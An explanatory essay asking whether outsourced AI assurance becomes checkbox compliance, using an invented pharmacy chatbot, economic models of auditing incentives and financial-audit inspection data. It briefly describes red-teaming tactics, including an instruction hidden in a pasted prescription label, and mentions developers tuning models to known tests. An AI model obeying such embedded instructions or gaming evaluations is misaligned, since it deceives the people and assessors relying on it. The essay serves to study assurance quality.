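# Does AI assurance outsourced at scale degrade into checkbox compliance?

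## What is AI assurance, and what would make it a checkbox exercise?

AI assurance is work that gives other people grounds to trust claims about an AI system. For example, a company may claim that its hiring software treats men and women alike, or that its model will not help anyone build a weapon. An assessor, meaning any person or firm that does assurance work, then tests the system, reads the company's records, interviews its staff and reports the findings. Customers, insurers and regulators rely on these findings because most of them could not check the claim themselves. The field takes its terms mainly from financial auditing, product testing and computer security, and uses them loosely.

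Companies that build or use AI do some of this work in house and pay outside firms for the rest. As outsourcing grows, people in the field worry that it will become checkbox compliance, meaning assurance that satisfies the formal requirement but could not have revealed a serious problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of the most advanced AI developers, lists the danger of "a checkbox exercise" first among the challenges. The research agenda in Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* includes the question of which incentives would reward good work over "performative compliance".

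### Evaluation, red-teaming, audit and certification

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. Customers ask it which medicines to take with food, what to do about a missed dose and when to see a doctor. The chain rents the underlying language model from a large developer and adds a drug database, some instructions and a rule that hard questions go to a human pharmacist. The chatbot and all the details about it below are invented. The main kinds of assurance work would each give the chain something different.

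An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Here the assessor might ask the chatbot 2,000 medicine questions with known answers and find that it gets 96% of them right. The chain receives a measurement that applies only to the kinds of questions in the set.

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm. A red-teamer might pose as a doctor to get advice meant for professionals, hide an instruction inside a pasted prescription label, or keep chatting for forty turns to see whether the system stops following the referral rule. The chain receives a list of failures and the steps to reproduce them, but not a meaningful failure rate, because the tester was looking for failures.

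An audit looks at the organisation as well as the software. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to establish that its information is accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. The chatbot's auditor would check who approved last month's model update, whether staff follow the referral rule, and whether the logs support the 96% figure, then give the chain an opinion with reasons.

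Certification produces a mark that outsiders can recognise without reading anything, but what the mark means depends on what was certified. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study based on 15 interviews with professionals and experts, uses "certification" to refer to the competence of individual people. Companies can be certified too, and UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, is working on approval for the firms that certify AI management systems against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. If the pharmacy chain held such a certificate, its customers would know that it had orderly procedures for managing AI, but not whether the chatbot's advice on a missed dose was right.

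Authors use "audit" and "assurance" differently. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" only for a retrospective, somewhat punitive check on outcomes. They use "assurance" for a broader, more constructive process that continues throughout a system's life and also covers how people built it. Brundage and colleagues call much of that broader process "auditing". Using "assurance" in the broad sense, with audit as one part of it, causes the least confusion.

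### Who does the work

The pharmacy chain signs a contract with, say, a large professional services firm. The firm has plenty of people who understand controls and reports but few who can attack a language model, so it subcontracts the red-teaming to a specialist company. The specialist plans the attacks and finds that it needs 300 hours of conversation in English, Polish and Urdu. It subcontracts those conversations to a platform for data work, which is the paid human labelling, rating, writing and adversarial prompting used to train and test AI. The platform splits the job among individual workers, who each see a chat window and a rating form. Meanwhile, the professional services firm sends the transcripts for sorting to its own offshore delivery centre, a remote and cheaper office.

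The results then go back up. The ratings are collected in a spreadsheet, which the specialist summarizes in two pages. Those pages are cut to a paragraph in the main report, which may appear on the chain's website as the words "independently tested". Information can be lost at any of these steps without anyone being dishonest. A worker who has never heard of a drug may give a dangerous answer full marks for being helpful and polite, and nobody above that worker has to read the conversation.

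Subcontracting is not a fault in itself, since the specialist is probably much better at breaking chatbots than the firm that hired it. Brundage and colleagues expect subcontracting to be common in the near to medium term because few organisations have all the necessary skills, and they recommend it where one firm lacks some of them. They also warn that accountability weakens across such teams. They therefore recommend that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit, from its scope to its conclusions, and that contracts pass duties such as confidentiality on to each subcontractor.

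Another gap is that the pharmacy's assessor can test the chatbot but probably cannot see inside the rented model it runs on. The model's developer may have hired its own assessors. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model or system the company builds on.

Calling these people "third-party" doesn't establish how independent they are. Groves and colleagues call a company's assessment of itself first-party, an assessment by someone under contract to the company second-party, and only an assessment with no such contract third-party. By that definition, nearly all paid outside assurance is second-party, though they concede that the line blurs in practice. Kim and colleagues count anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as third-party. So a chain that advertises a third-party audit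 has told its customers that an outsider did the work, but not who chose or paid the outsider.

### Four tests of substance

Substantive evaluation is assurance designed for the system at hand, able to find serious problems and to change a decision. Four questions separate it from checkbox work:

1. Was the scope fitted to the system?
2. Could the work have found a serious problem?
3. Did someone competent judge the evidence?
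4. Could the result change a decision?

These four questions are about how the assessor did the work, not the verdict. An assessor who looks hard and finds nothing can pass all four, and one who lists thirty trivial findings can still fail.

Assurance of the chatbot could produce either of two short reports. The first runs to eleven pages. The assessor gave the chatbot 500 general safety prompts, all in English and from a public list (insults, bomb-making, requests for private data), and scored 99.2% of the replies as safe. The assessor also relied on documents the chain supplied to confirm that it has an AI policy, a responsible manager and annual staff training. An analyst filled in the template and a partner signed it. The conclusion is that the system "aligns with recognised good practice". The report arrived three weeks after the chatbot went live.

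The second report is nine pages long and arrived two weeks before launch. The assessor began by asking pharmacists which mistakes could kill somebody. One was taking methotrexate daily, which can be fatal; arthritis patients take it once a week. Testers wrote 60 conversations in which a customer wrongly assumes a daily dose, and the chatbot went along with it in seven. They also noticed that the chatbot left out the line sending people to a pharmacist when it replied in Polish. A hospital pharmacist read every transcript that involved a high-risk drug. The assessor recommended that the chatbot refuse dosing questions about eleven named drugs until a retest. The chain had agreed beforehand that its chief pharmacist could delay the launch based on the findings.

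The first report fails on scope because nothing in it concerns medicines, and the same eleven pages could be used for a bank. It fails the second test because no prompt on the list could have exposed a wrong dose. The partner who signed it may know a lot about corporate controls, but nobody who knows about drugs saw any of the answers. The chatbot was also already live, and nobody had agreed what would happen if it scored badly. Checkbox compliance like this is hard to catch because every sentence in the report, including the 99.2% figure, may be true, so a reader looking for errors may not find any.

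The second report passes, within limits. Seven failures in 60 conversations prove that the fault exists but not how often real customers would meet it, and the assessor did not look at privacy at all. A careful assessor would state those limits and how much confidence the work can support. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale for that confidence, called AI Assurance Levels. A report can also pass some of the tests and fail others. The same nine pages would have been good testing but poor assurance if they had gone to a junior manager a month after launch.

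The other tests may depend most on scope. Brundage and colleagues warn that narrow scopes let organisations meet their commitments in form but not in substance. They want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen an inquiry when something turns up, although a client might prefer them to confirm the measurements it has already picked.

### Standardised, cheap and hollow

The thin report used a template, presumably cost little and had no substance. These are three separate features, and much of the argument about scale mistakenly treats them as a single fault.

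Kim and colleagues offer some evidence that work done from a template need not be superficial. They built a standard kit with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, fixed interview questions for each kind of participant, a rubric of good practice, and a report template. They then used it on two very different systems, one that tags business documents in a large private firm and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. This is an early result, since the researchers were testing their own kit on two cases, alongside six expert interviews. But one good example is enough to show that standard forms can produce specific findings.

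Standards can still do damage. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted standards for consistency and clarity about scope, while others found that standards narrowed the work and its results. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards turn into box-ticking, while loose ones let clients shop around for an agreeable opinion.

Price is also separate from whether assurance is standardised or substantive. Once somebody competent has written the 60 methotrexate conversations, running them after every model update costs very little, and the run could still catch a lethal error, provided that a pharmacist also wrote the marking scheme. Consultants could also spend four months interviewing the chain's managers and deliver an expensive, bespoke 120-page study without testing the chatbot. Standardised work can also be expensive. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance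 roadmap* (2025) cites the Common Criteria, a long-standing scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the cost drove many firms away.

A low price does harm when it comes from cutting the step that would have found the fault. In the second report, that step was the time the hospital pharmacist spent reading, which is also what a rival bidder would cut first.

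### Ritual and decoupling

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation for hollow compliance. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures, such as departments, policies and reporting lines, to gain legitimacy, even when these do little for the work itself. Funders, regulators and the public expect a proper organisation to have such structures, and support those that do, whether or not the structures help. But the official rules often clash with the demands of daily work, so organisations keep the formal structure on display while working differently in practice. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It survives because everyone assumes good faith and nobody inspects very closely.

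The pharmacy chain could decouple its policy from its practice without meaning to. It has an AI policy and a manager responsible for AI, but the engineer who changes the chatbot's instructions has read neither the policy nor the manager's emails. An assessor who confirms only that the policy exists would not discover that the engineer works without it.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government during the 1980s and 1990s. He argued that auditors increasingly checked an organisation's systems of control instead of the underlying activity, because those systems leave records that an outsider can inspect. For example, a file of teaching-quality procedures is easier to audit than teaching itself. Auditing could then become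 a ritual that produces comfort without much knowledge. It is also hard to discredit, because nobody can tell whether an audit helped when nothing goes wrong, and the usual response when something does go wrong is to ask for more auditing.

Power described two ways auditing can fail. One is decoupling, where a compliance office deals with the auditors and everyone else carries on as before. The other is colonisation, where the audit changes the work itself, so that people produce whatever the auditor can count. Colonisation is an obvious risk in AI, since developers can tune a model to a known test. Brundage and colleagues make a similar point through Goodhart's law, the observation that people who must hit a metric will optimise it and neglect what it was meant to measure.

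Power's theory interprets institutions. It does not measure how many audits would have missed a planted error, and it explains failure more readily than success. But even a somewhat ceremonial check can change behaviour in advance, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an outside review may invest earlier in safeguards. Ritual is a mechanism to look for in the evidence, but an industry whose audits are partly ritual can still catch serious faults.

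### Why demand is growing

Until recently, outside assessment of the most advanced models was voluntary. On 6 July 2026 Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier AI. The comparable laws in California and New York State do not require them. (New York City has a narrower law on bias audits of hiring tools.) The Illinois law covers "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

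SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each such company to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie payment to the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of "employing or contracting with" experts in the safety of frontier models, so an audit firm may hire the expertise it lacks. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must list the personnel involved.

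The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". It is not clear what those are for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria existed. In a newspaper column that July, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) complained that the statute describes a profession that does not exist.

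The object of the audit resembles what Power described. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, but the company writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it would treat a model as dangerous. A company could therefore write an undemanding framework and comply with it in full. Several other provisions make a checkbox exercise less likely. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions, and required them to describe material deviations and assess whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Morrison Foerster notes that if the company has broken its own framework, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.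 The audit's result could therefore change a decision. Whether the audit could find a serious problem will depend on how the first auditors interpret their role.

As of early December 2026, the Act is law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, a year before the audit duty begins. Congress could still intervene. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported on a bipartisan House proposal in June that would let federal law override state AI laws for three years, a period that might include the first audits.

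Britain's approach, by contrast, is voluntary. In its September 2025 policy roadmap, the UK government set out plans to grow the assurance market and make assurance a recognised profession. Ministers considered quality marks for assurance processes and accreditation for assurance firms, but judged the market too immature for either to achieve much yet. The main result so far, described in BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, is a group under the chartered institute for IT. It has an initial term of one year and is drafting a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assessors need from their clients.

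Figures for the industry's size are rough. The UK government put the British market at £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024, with 524 companies and about 12,500 jobs, and thinks it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. The same paper mentions an estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms and describes third-party providers as a relatively small part of the market. The forecasts are even rougher. The BCS announcement includes both the government's figure, which implies more than eighteenfold growth, and a trade-body director's mention of sixfold growth. For red-teaming alone, The Business Research Company's *AI Red Teaming Services Global Market Report 2026* gives worldwide sales of $1.75 billion in 2025 and $2.26 billion in 2026. This commercial estimate, from a company that sells market reports, is better evidence of the market's growth than of its size.

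Much of the demand for AI assurance arises without any legal requirement. *One year on*, a September 2026 notice from the British technology trade body techUK, describes investors who want assurance evidence before they invest, insurers who consider it in coverage decisions, and procurement teams who write AI governance into contracts. They buy assurance, or ask others to buy it, in a market that techUK says has no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. The UK government calls the quality of the assurance on sale "currently unclear".

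## Why might a competitive market reward thin assurance?

Firms that do poor work normally lose business to competitors because customers notice, but the pharmacy chain might not notice that one of its reports is thin. Both reports look professional, and the thin one has the more reassuring number. If none of the chain's customers are harmed, or nobody traces the harm to the chatbot, the chain may never learn which report was worth the money.

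### Quality the buyer never sees

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter give clothes as an example of a search good, which shoppers can inspect before they pay, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they can judge once they drink it. The buyer of a credence good cannot judge its quality even afterwards. For example, a driver whose car has been repaired knows that it runs again, but not whether it needed the new engine.

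*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes how a dishonest expert can exploit this advantage. A mechanic can replace an engine that needed only an adjustment, make the adjustment but bill for a new engine, or make the adjustment when the car needed a new engine. Buyers who know the trade seem to do better. The paper cites a Swiss study which found that the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations.

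The main danger in assurance is that a provider does too little work but charges for a full assessment. A car owner usually discovers an inadequate repair when the engine fails again, but a badly tested chatbot goes on answering questions, so the buyer may not notice the problem.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a market can keep experts honest if customers are alike, if it is impractical to get the diagnosis from one expert and the repair from another, and if either the customer can verify which treatment the expert provided or the law makes the expert liable for an inadequate one. Every model they review assumes either verification or liability, but AI assurance may have neither. The client sees the report but can't see how many hours somebody spent reading transcripts, and without agreed standards a court would struggle to decide what counted as adequate work.

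Their model also leaves out the effort of diagnosis, which is nearly the whole product in assurance. *Experts vs. Discounters* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2007) includes that effort. In its model, experts whose effort nobody can observe compete with discounters who cannot diagnose at all. Customers may take an expert's advice and then buy from a discounter. The pharmacy chain could do the same by asking a careful assessor for a proposal, learning from it that methotrexate is the thing to worry about, and hiring a cheaper firm. Careful assessors would then have a reason to keep their proposals vague.

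Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how hidden quality can make a whole market collapse. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times as much, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them and the average falls again. The same problem arises at any price, so no cars are sold.

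Careful assessors are like the owners of good cars in Akerlof's market. If clients will pay only what an average report is worth, a firm that spends more than that on each report loses money. But unlike a car's owner, who cannot change the car's quality, an assessor decides how carefully to look on every job, so a good firm can stay in the market and become a bad one. Companies that need a report because of a law or a customer's contract also cannot walk away, as Akerlof's buyers can, so the market for AI assurance could keep growing while its quality fell.

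### Paying for what can be counted

A client that worries about quality might write targets into the contract, such as 5,000 test conversations, three languages and delivery by 1 June. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why that can backfire. Their opening example is a plan to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure.

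In the model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, and a stronger reward for one task pulls attention away from the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be, and sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage. It is easy to measure how many conversations an assessor runs with the chatbot, but much harder to measure how well they work out which conversations could reveal a lethal mistake. Paying per conversation therefore gives the assessor an incentive to write easy ones.

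Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to split the job, giving one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest. The chain could pay a platform for each completed conversation and pay a pharmacist by the day to choose the topics and read the answers. In their model, a fixed wage works because people will do a certain amount of work without any incentive. But a firm that has won a fixed-fee contract by bidding low keeps whatever it doesn't spend, and its managers may not leave the pharmacist free to do that work.

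### When the client pays, and when it wants only the certificate

The company under assessment usually chooses and pays the assessor, and even if it can recognise good work, it may not want bad news. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that assessors who hope for repeat business have an incentive to be lenient. They point to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could try another. Many securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings.

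A client can offer an auditor more than the fee for the current job. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on the design of AI audits, cites a finding that financial auditors did worse audits for clients who had signalled that they might buy other services later. In AI, the client also controls access. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators, because it does not address pending job offers and cannot stop an evaluator from worrying about being invited back. Bak-Coleman is a harsh critic of the group behind the standard, but both pressures are plausible in a field with so few large developers.

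Some of those who pay see the problem too. In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported, said that pooled or government funding would be better. (A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, discussed later, tested an arrangement of that kind on environmental auditors.)

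A client that wants only the certificate may know which assessor is thorough and deliberately choose another. Because this client isn't being deceived, giving buyers better information, the usual cure for a lemons market, could make things worse. The client could use a public ranking of assessors by strictness to avoid the strict ones. The information has to reach the people who rely on the certificate.

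Vague requirements make the certificate easy to get. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a gap in the White House accord of 29 September 2026, in which large AI companies agreed to bring in outside assessors. The accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules, but her description seems right. If either assessment meets the commitment, a developer with no interest in the findings will buy the cheaper one.

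The more valuable a certificate is, the greater the temptation to seek a lenient certifier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments license several competing private bodies to set standards and certify developers, who would then receive a safe harbour from liability. The case for competition is that rival bodies would experiment with new methods, such as automated monitoring, and avoid a single regulator's uniform rules. A body could also withdraw a developer's protection for non-compliance. But a developer that mainly wants protection from lawsuits would look for the least demanding body, so competition would reward leniency as well as new methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than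 people.

### When thorough work pays

An assessor's choice can be written as a simple condition. Suppose that the fee is the same for thorough and thin work, because the client either can't tell them apart or doesn't care. Thin work saves the difference in cost but carries a risk. Let q be the chance that somebody exposes it, and L the assessor's loss if they do, including fines, damages and lost business. Thorough work pays only if

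q × L ≥ C(thorough) − C(thin)

where C is the cost of each kind of work. Say that a thorough assessment of the chatbot costs $200,000 and a thin one $20,000. Thin work then saves $180,000. If exposure would cost the assessor $1 million, q must be at least 18% for thorough work to pay.

Suppose that a regulator re-examines 5% of all reports and recognises 60% of the thin ones among them. Then q is 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%, and L must reach $6 million. If L stays at $1 million, the regulator would have to re-examine 30% of reports. These figures are invented, but they show why occasional checks with modest penalties may achieve little.

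Thorough work is also more likely to turn up something the client dislikes. If there is a 20% chance that it loses the assessor a client worth $300,000 in future profit, that adds $60,000 to the expected cost of being thorough, and with L at $1 million the required q rises from 18% to 24%. The regulator may also reject good work by mistake. If it does so for 10% of the thorough reports it re-examines, thoroughness lowers the chance of punishment by only 2.5 percentage points, and L must be $7.2 million to make thoroughness worthwhile.

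A smaller cost gap makes thin work less attractive. If reusable tests brought the cost of thorough work down to $50,000, thin work would save only $30,000, and a 3% chance of losing $1 million would just offset that saving.

### Reputation and the size of the firm

The best-known reason for optimism is that large audit firms have more reputation to lose. In *Auditor size and audit quality*, DeAngelo (1981) defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it, and argued that it rises with the size of the audit firm.

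*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out the reasoning. Auditors have to learn each new client's business, so later audits are cheaper than the first. Firms therefore bid below cost to win a client and make the money back in later years. This gives the client some power, because the auditor loses those later profits if the client leaves. But an auditor who cheats to please one client also risks losing all the others. The auditor's future profits from those other clients act as a "collateral bond", which is larger for a large firm, so size raises L in the condition above.

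Suppose a firm has 100 clients, each worth $100,000 in future profit. Doing thin work for one of them saves $180,000 but puts the $9.9 million from the other 99 at risk. With q at 3%, the expected loss is $297,000, so the firm does the job properly. A firm with five such clients has only $400,000 at risk from the other four and an expected loss of $12,000, so it does the thin work.

The argument is weaker if the large firm adopts a thin template for every client, because it then saves $18 million and risks only $10 million in future profits from all 100 clients. Even if the firm were certain to be exposed, this loss would not deter it unless fines or damages made up the difference. DeAngelo's bond works well to stop a firm from doing one client a favour, but less well to stop it from making all its work cheaper, which is the worry about assurance at scale.

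The bond also depends on having many clients. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, treats diversified fee income as the key private incentive for quality. A specialist in frontier models has only a handful of possible clients and may depend heavily on each. A general consulting firm is more diversified, but it also has more services it might sell to the company it is assessing.

Simunic and Stein noted that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing, and they found the link between the bond and the chance of discovering a problem vague. An auditor with money at stake has a reason to report the problems it finds, but it may lack the skill to find them. The early evidence they reviewed was mixed. Among 51 listed American companies that switched between one of the eight biggest audit firms and a smaller one, share prices moved in the expected direction, but not by a statistically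 significant amount. The big firms charged significantly more in a sample of 136 Australian companies but not in a sample of 397 American audits. More recently, Moon (2018), in *Do Clients Get What They Pay For*, reported that the premiums particular audit firms charge across their clients are associated with higher quality, while unusually high fees on single engagements are not. That fits the idea that some firms have a reputation worth paying for.

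But reputation may stop keeping auditors honest as reputable auditors gain market share. *The Market for Liars* (McLennan and Park, 2003) models a market with reputable auditors, who refuse bribes because they fear losing future fees, and disreputable ones, who accept them. A reputable auditor would take no bribe smaller than the chance of being caught times the value of those future fees, which is the same calculation as q × L. Reputable auditors can charge more because lenders trust their reports, but as their share grows, this premium eventually shrinks, which weakens their reason to stay honest. Beyond a certain share, honest auditing based on reputation cannot last. Contrary to DeAngelo, McLennan and Park conclude that reputation works only if something keeps new firms out of the reputable group.

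Their model is simplified, since it lets auditors lose a good reputation but never earn one. Still, it suggests a problem for governments that want the assurance industry to expand quickly. Licensing could provide a barrier to entry. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law of September 2026, SB 813, that lets organisations earn a state designation as independent verifiers by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods. Verifiers have reason to protect a designation if it is hard to get and the state is willing to revoke it.

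### Repeat business, expert buyers, insurers and liability

Repeat business raises L when the repeat customer is someone who relies on the report. A hospital group that reads assessments of dozens of medical chatbots each year may learn which firms' reports miss things, and can refuse to accept their work again. When the repeat customer is the company under assessment, repeat business has the opposite effect, because the assessor's future income depends on not upsetting that company.

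Expert buyers raise q if they read the work and L if they act on what they find. Simunic and Stein note that companies selling shares to the public for the first time often replaced a local accountant with a well-known national firm, reportedly under pressure from underwriters, the banks that sell the shares. They thought this could be rational, since investors can see an auditor's name but not the details of the audit, though critics called it bias. But an underwriter who looks only at the name makes a reputation more valuable without making thin work easier to detect. Some clients also seem to want quality. In an essay with Angela Pettinicchio, Erinc found that companies prefer auditors who do better in inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that oversees auditors. Those clients could use inspection results, which buyers of AI assurance mostly lack.

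Brundage and colleagues see insurers as natural buyers of audits, because an insurer that misjudges a risk pays for the mistake. An insurer can raise q by comparing assessors' reports with later claims, and L by refusing to recognise an assessor whose clients keep having accidents. This only works if the insurer covers the harm and sees enough claims to learn from. An insurer whose policy excludes the chatbot's medical advice has no reason to read about methotrexate. Brundage and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well such alternatives to client payment work.

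Legal liability raises L directly, and it may also raise q, since an injured customer's lawyer has reason to go through the assessor's files. But liability deters thin assurance only if the lawyer can show what a competent assessor would have done and the assessor can pay. A firm with $500,000 in assets and no insurance can lose only $500,000, even if it is liable for $6 million. With q at 3%, its expected loss is $15,000, far less than the $180,000 it saves. Small firms with little to lose can therefore undercut careful ones, a risk to consider when examining price-cutting in SOC 2 reports, the accountants' reports on a company's security controls.

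### Pride, delay and honest incompetence

The condition assumes that assessors care only about money, but many also take pride in their work. A pharmacist who knows what daily methotrexate does to people will probably read the transcripts carefully even if nobody checks. This pride can keep work substantive even when q × L is far too low. But it does not protect a firm from being outbid, and a manager can defeat it by giving the pharmacist only two hours for the job. Pride lasts longest where some clients want to know the truth, as a chain might if its chief pharmacist was afraid of killing someone. Such a client will pay more to an assessor it trusts, so the assumption that both kinds of work earn the same fee no longer strictly holds.

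A loss deters less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $6 million loss five years from now is equivalent to losing about $3.7 million today, and the partner who signed the report may have retired by then.

The condition also assumes that assessors know which kind of work they are doing. The analyst who ran 500 stock safety prompts on the chatbot may have believed this was a good assessment, especially if every competitor used the same list. An analyst who believed this would not respond to a larger penalty, except perhaps by adding more disclaimers to the report. They would first need to learn that the prompts should have been about medicines.

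## What do inspections of financial audits show about quality at scale?

Financial auditing is assurance on a very large scale, and in many countries a public regulator inspects it. Every year inspectors review a selection of finished audits and judge whether the auditors did enough work. Nobody yet does this for AI assurance, so these inspections are some of the best evidence on whether a large assurance industry degrades into checkbox compliance.

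### How inspectors choose and judge an audit

The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It inspects audit firms every year if they regularly audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. According to *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, a study of 3,997 inspected audits from 2003 to 2012, the inspectors are experienced former auditors who spend about a week on each audit, reading the working papers and questioning the team. The firm can respond with further information before the inspectors reach a conclusion. In a survey cited by the study, partners at large firms said they could not predict which of their audits the PCAOB would choose, so they could not easily improve only those files.

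The PCAOB selects most audits for inspection by risk rather than at random. Its *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains that it reviewed 64 of Deloitte's audits in 2025, choosing 48 mainly because it saw a higher risk of error and 12 at random. A special team picked the other four to study particular topics, which that year included work sent to offshore delivery centres. Inspectors also read only part of each audit, usually the difficult part. A deficiency rate of 8% therefore doesn't mean that 8% of all audits are deficient. The true share could be lower, because inspectors focus on riskier audits and difficult areas, or higher, because they leave much of each file unread.

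Random selections would give a fairer estimate of a firm's deficiency rate than risk-based ones, but there are too few of them. None of the 24 Deloitte audits selected at random in 2024 and 2025 was deficient, and all the deficient ones came from the risk-based group. A firm with a true deficiency rate of 12% would still have about a 5% chance of 24 clean results.

A deficiency here means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. At one consumer goods company, for example, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record some of the revenue, and one of its samples was too small. The prices may all have been right, but the PCAOB often cannot tell because it sees the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, not the company's own books.

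The Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led the company to restate its accounts, although inspectors found 39 of them deficient. This is somewhat reassuring, but inspectors cannot examine the company's books, so they will miss some misstatements. The deficiencies also reflect more than paperwork problems. In the 2003–2012 data, the average deficiency rate was 27%, and an audit was about 11 percentage points more likely to have a deficiency if the company's accounts later needed restating.

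A deficiency rate is only a rough guide to checkbox compliance, because a deficient audit may have been careful in every area except one, and an audit with a complete file may still have missed a fraud.

Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) inspects audits of listed companies, banks and some insurers. Its grades range from good, through "limited improvements required", to "significant improvements required". It visits the twelve largest firms every year and the rest every three or six years, and favours audits that are risky or important to the market. In 2025–26 it added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms. According to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), the lower-risk audits did not differ significantly in quality from the high-risk ones. Choosing risky audits may therefore bias the results less than one might expect, at least in Britain.

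### Do larger firms do worse?

The four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, audit companies that make up about 80% of US stock market value. Their combined deficiency rate fell from 26% in both 2022 and 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The individual rates below come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Deficient audits in 2025 |
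|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 6 of 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 8 of 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 9 of 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 10 of 29 |

The Big Four have the best inspection results, which suggests that growth by itself does not make audits superficial. The pattern also holds in Britain, where the FRC judged that 79% of the 116 audits it inspected needed limited improvements at most. The share was at least 89% at each of the Big Four, 50% at BDO, and 46% at firms outside the largest six, though the FRC inspected only 13 audits in that last group.

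Small auditors do especially badly when they audit American brokerage firms. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before. Hood's *PCAOB: Broker-dealer audits improve* (2026) reports that auditors who do many such audits improved the most. This could mean that auditors learn by doing more audits, though audit firms with many clients may also have more money for training and more reason to fear a bad inspection.

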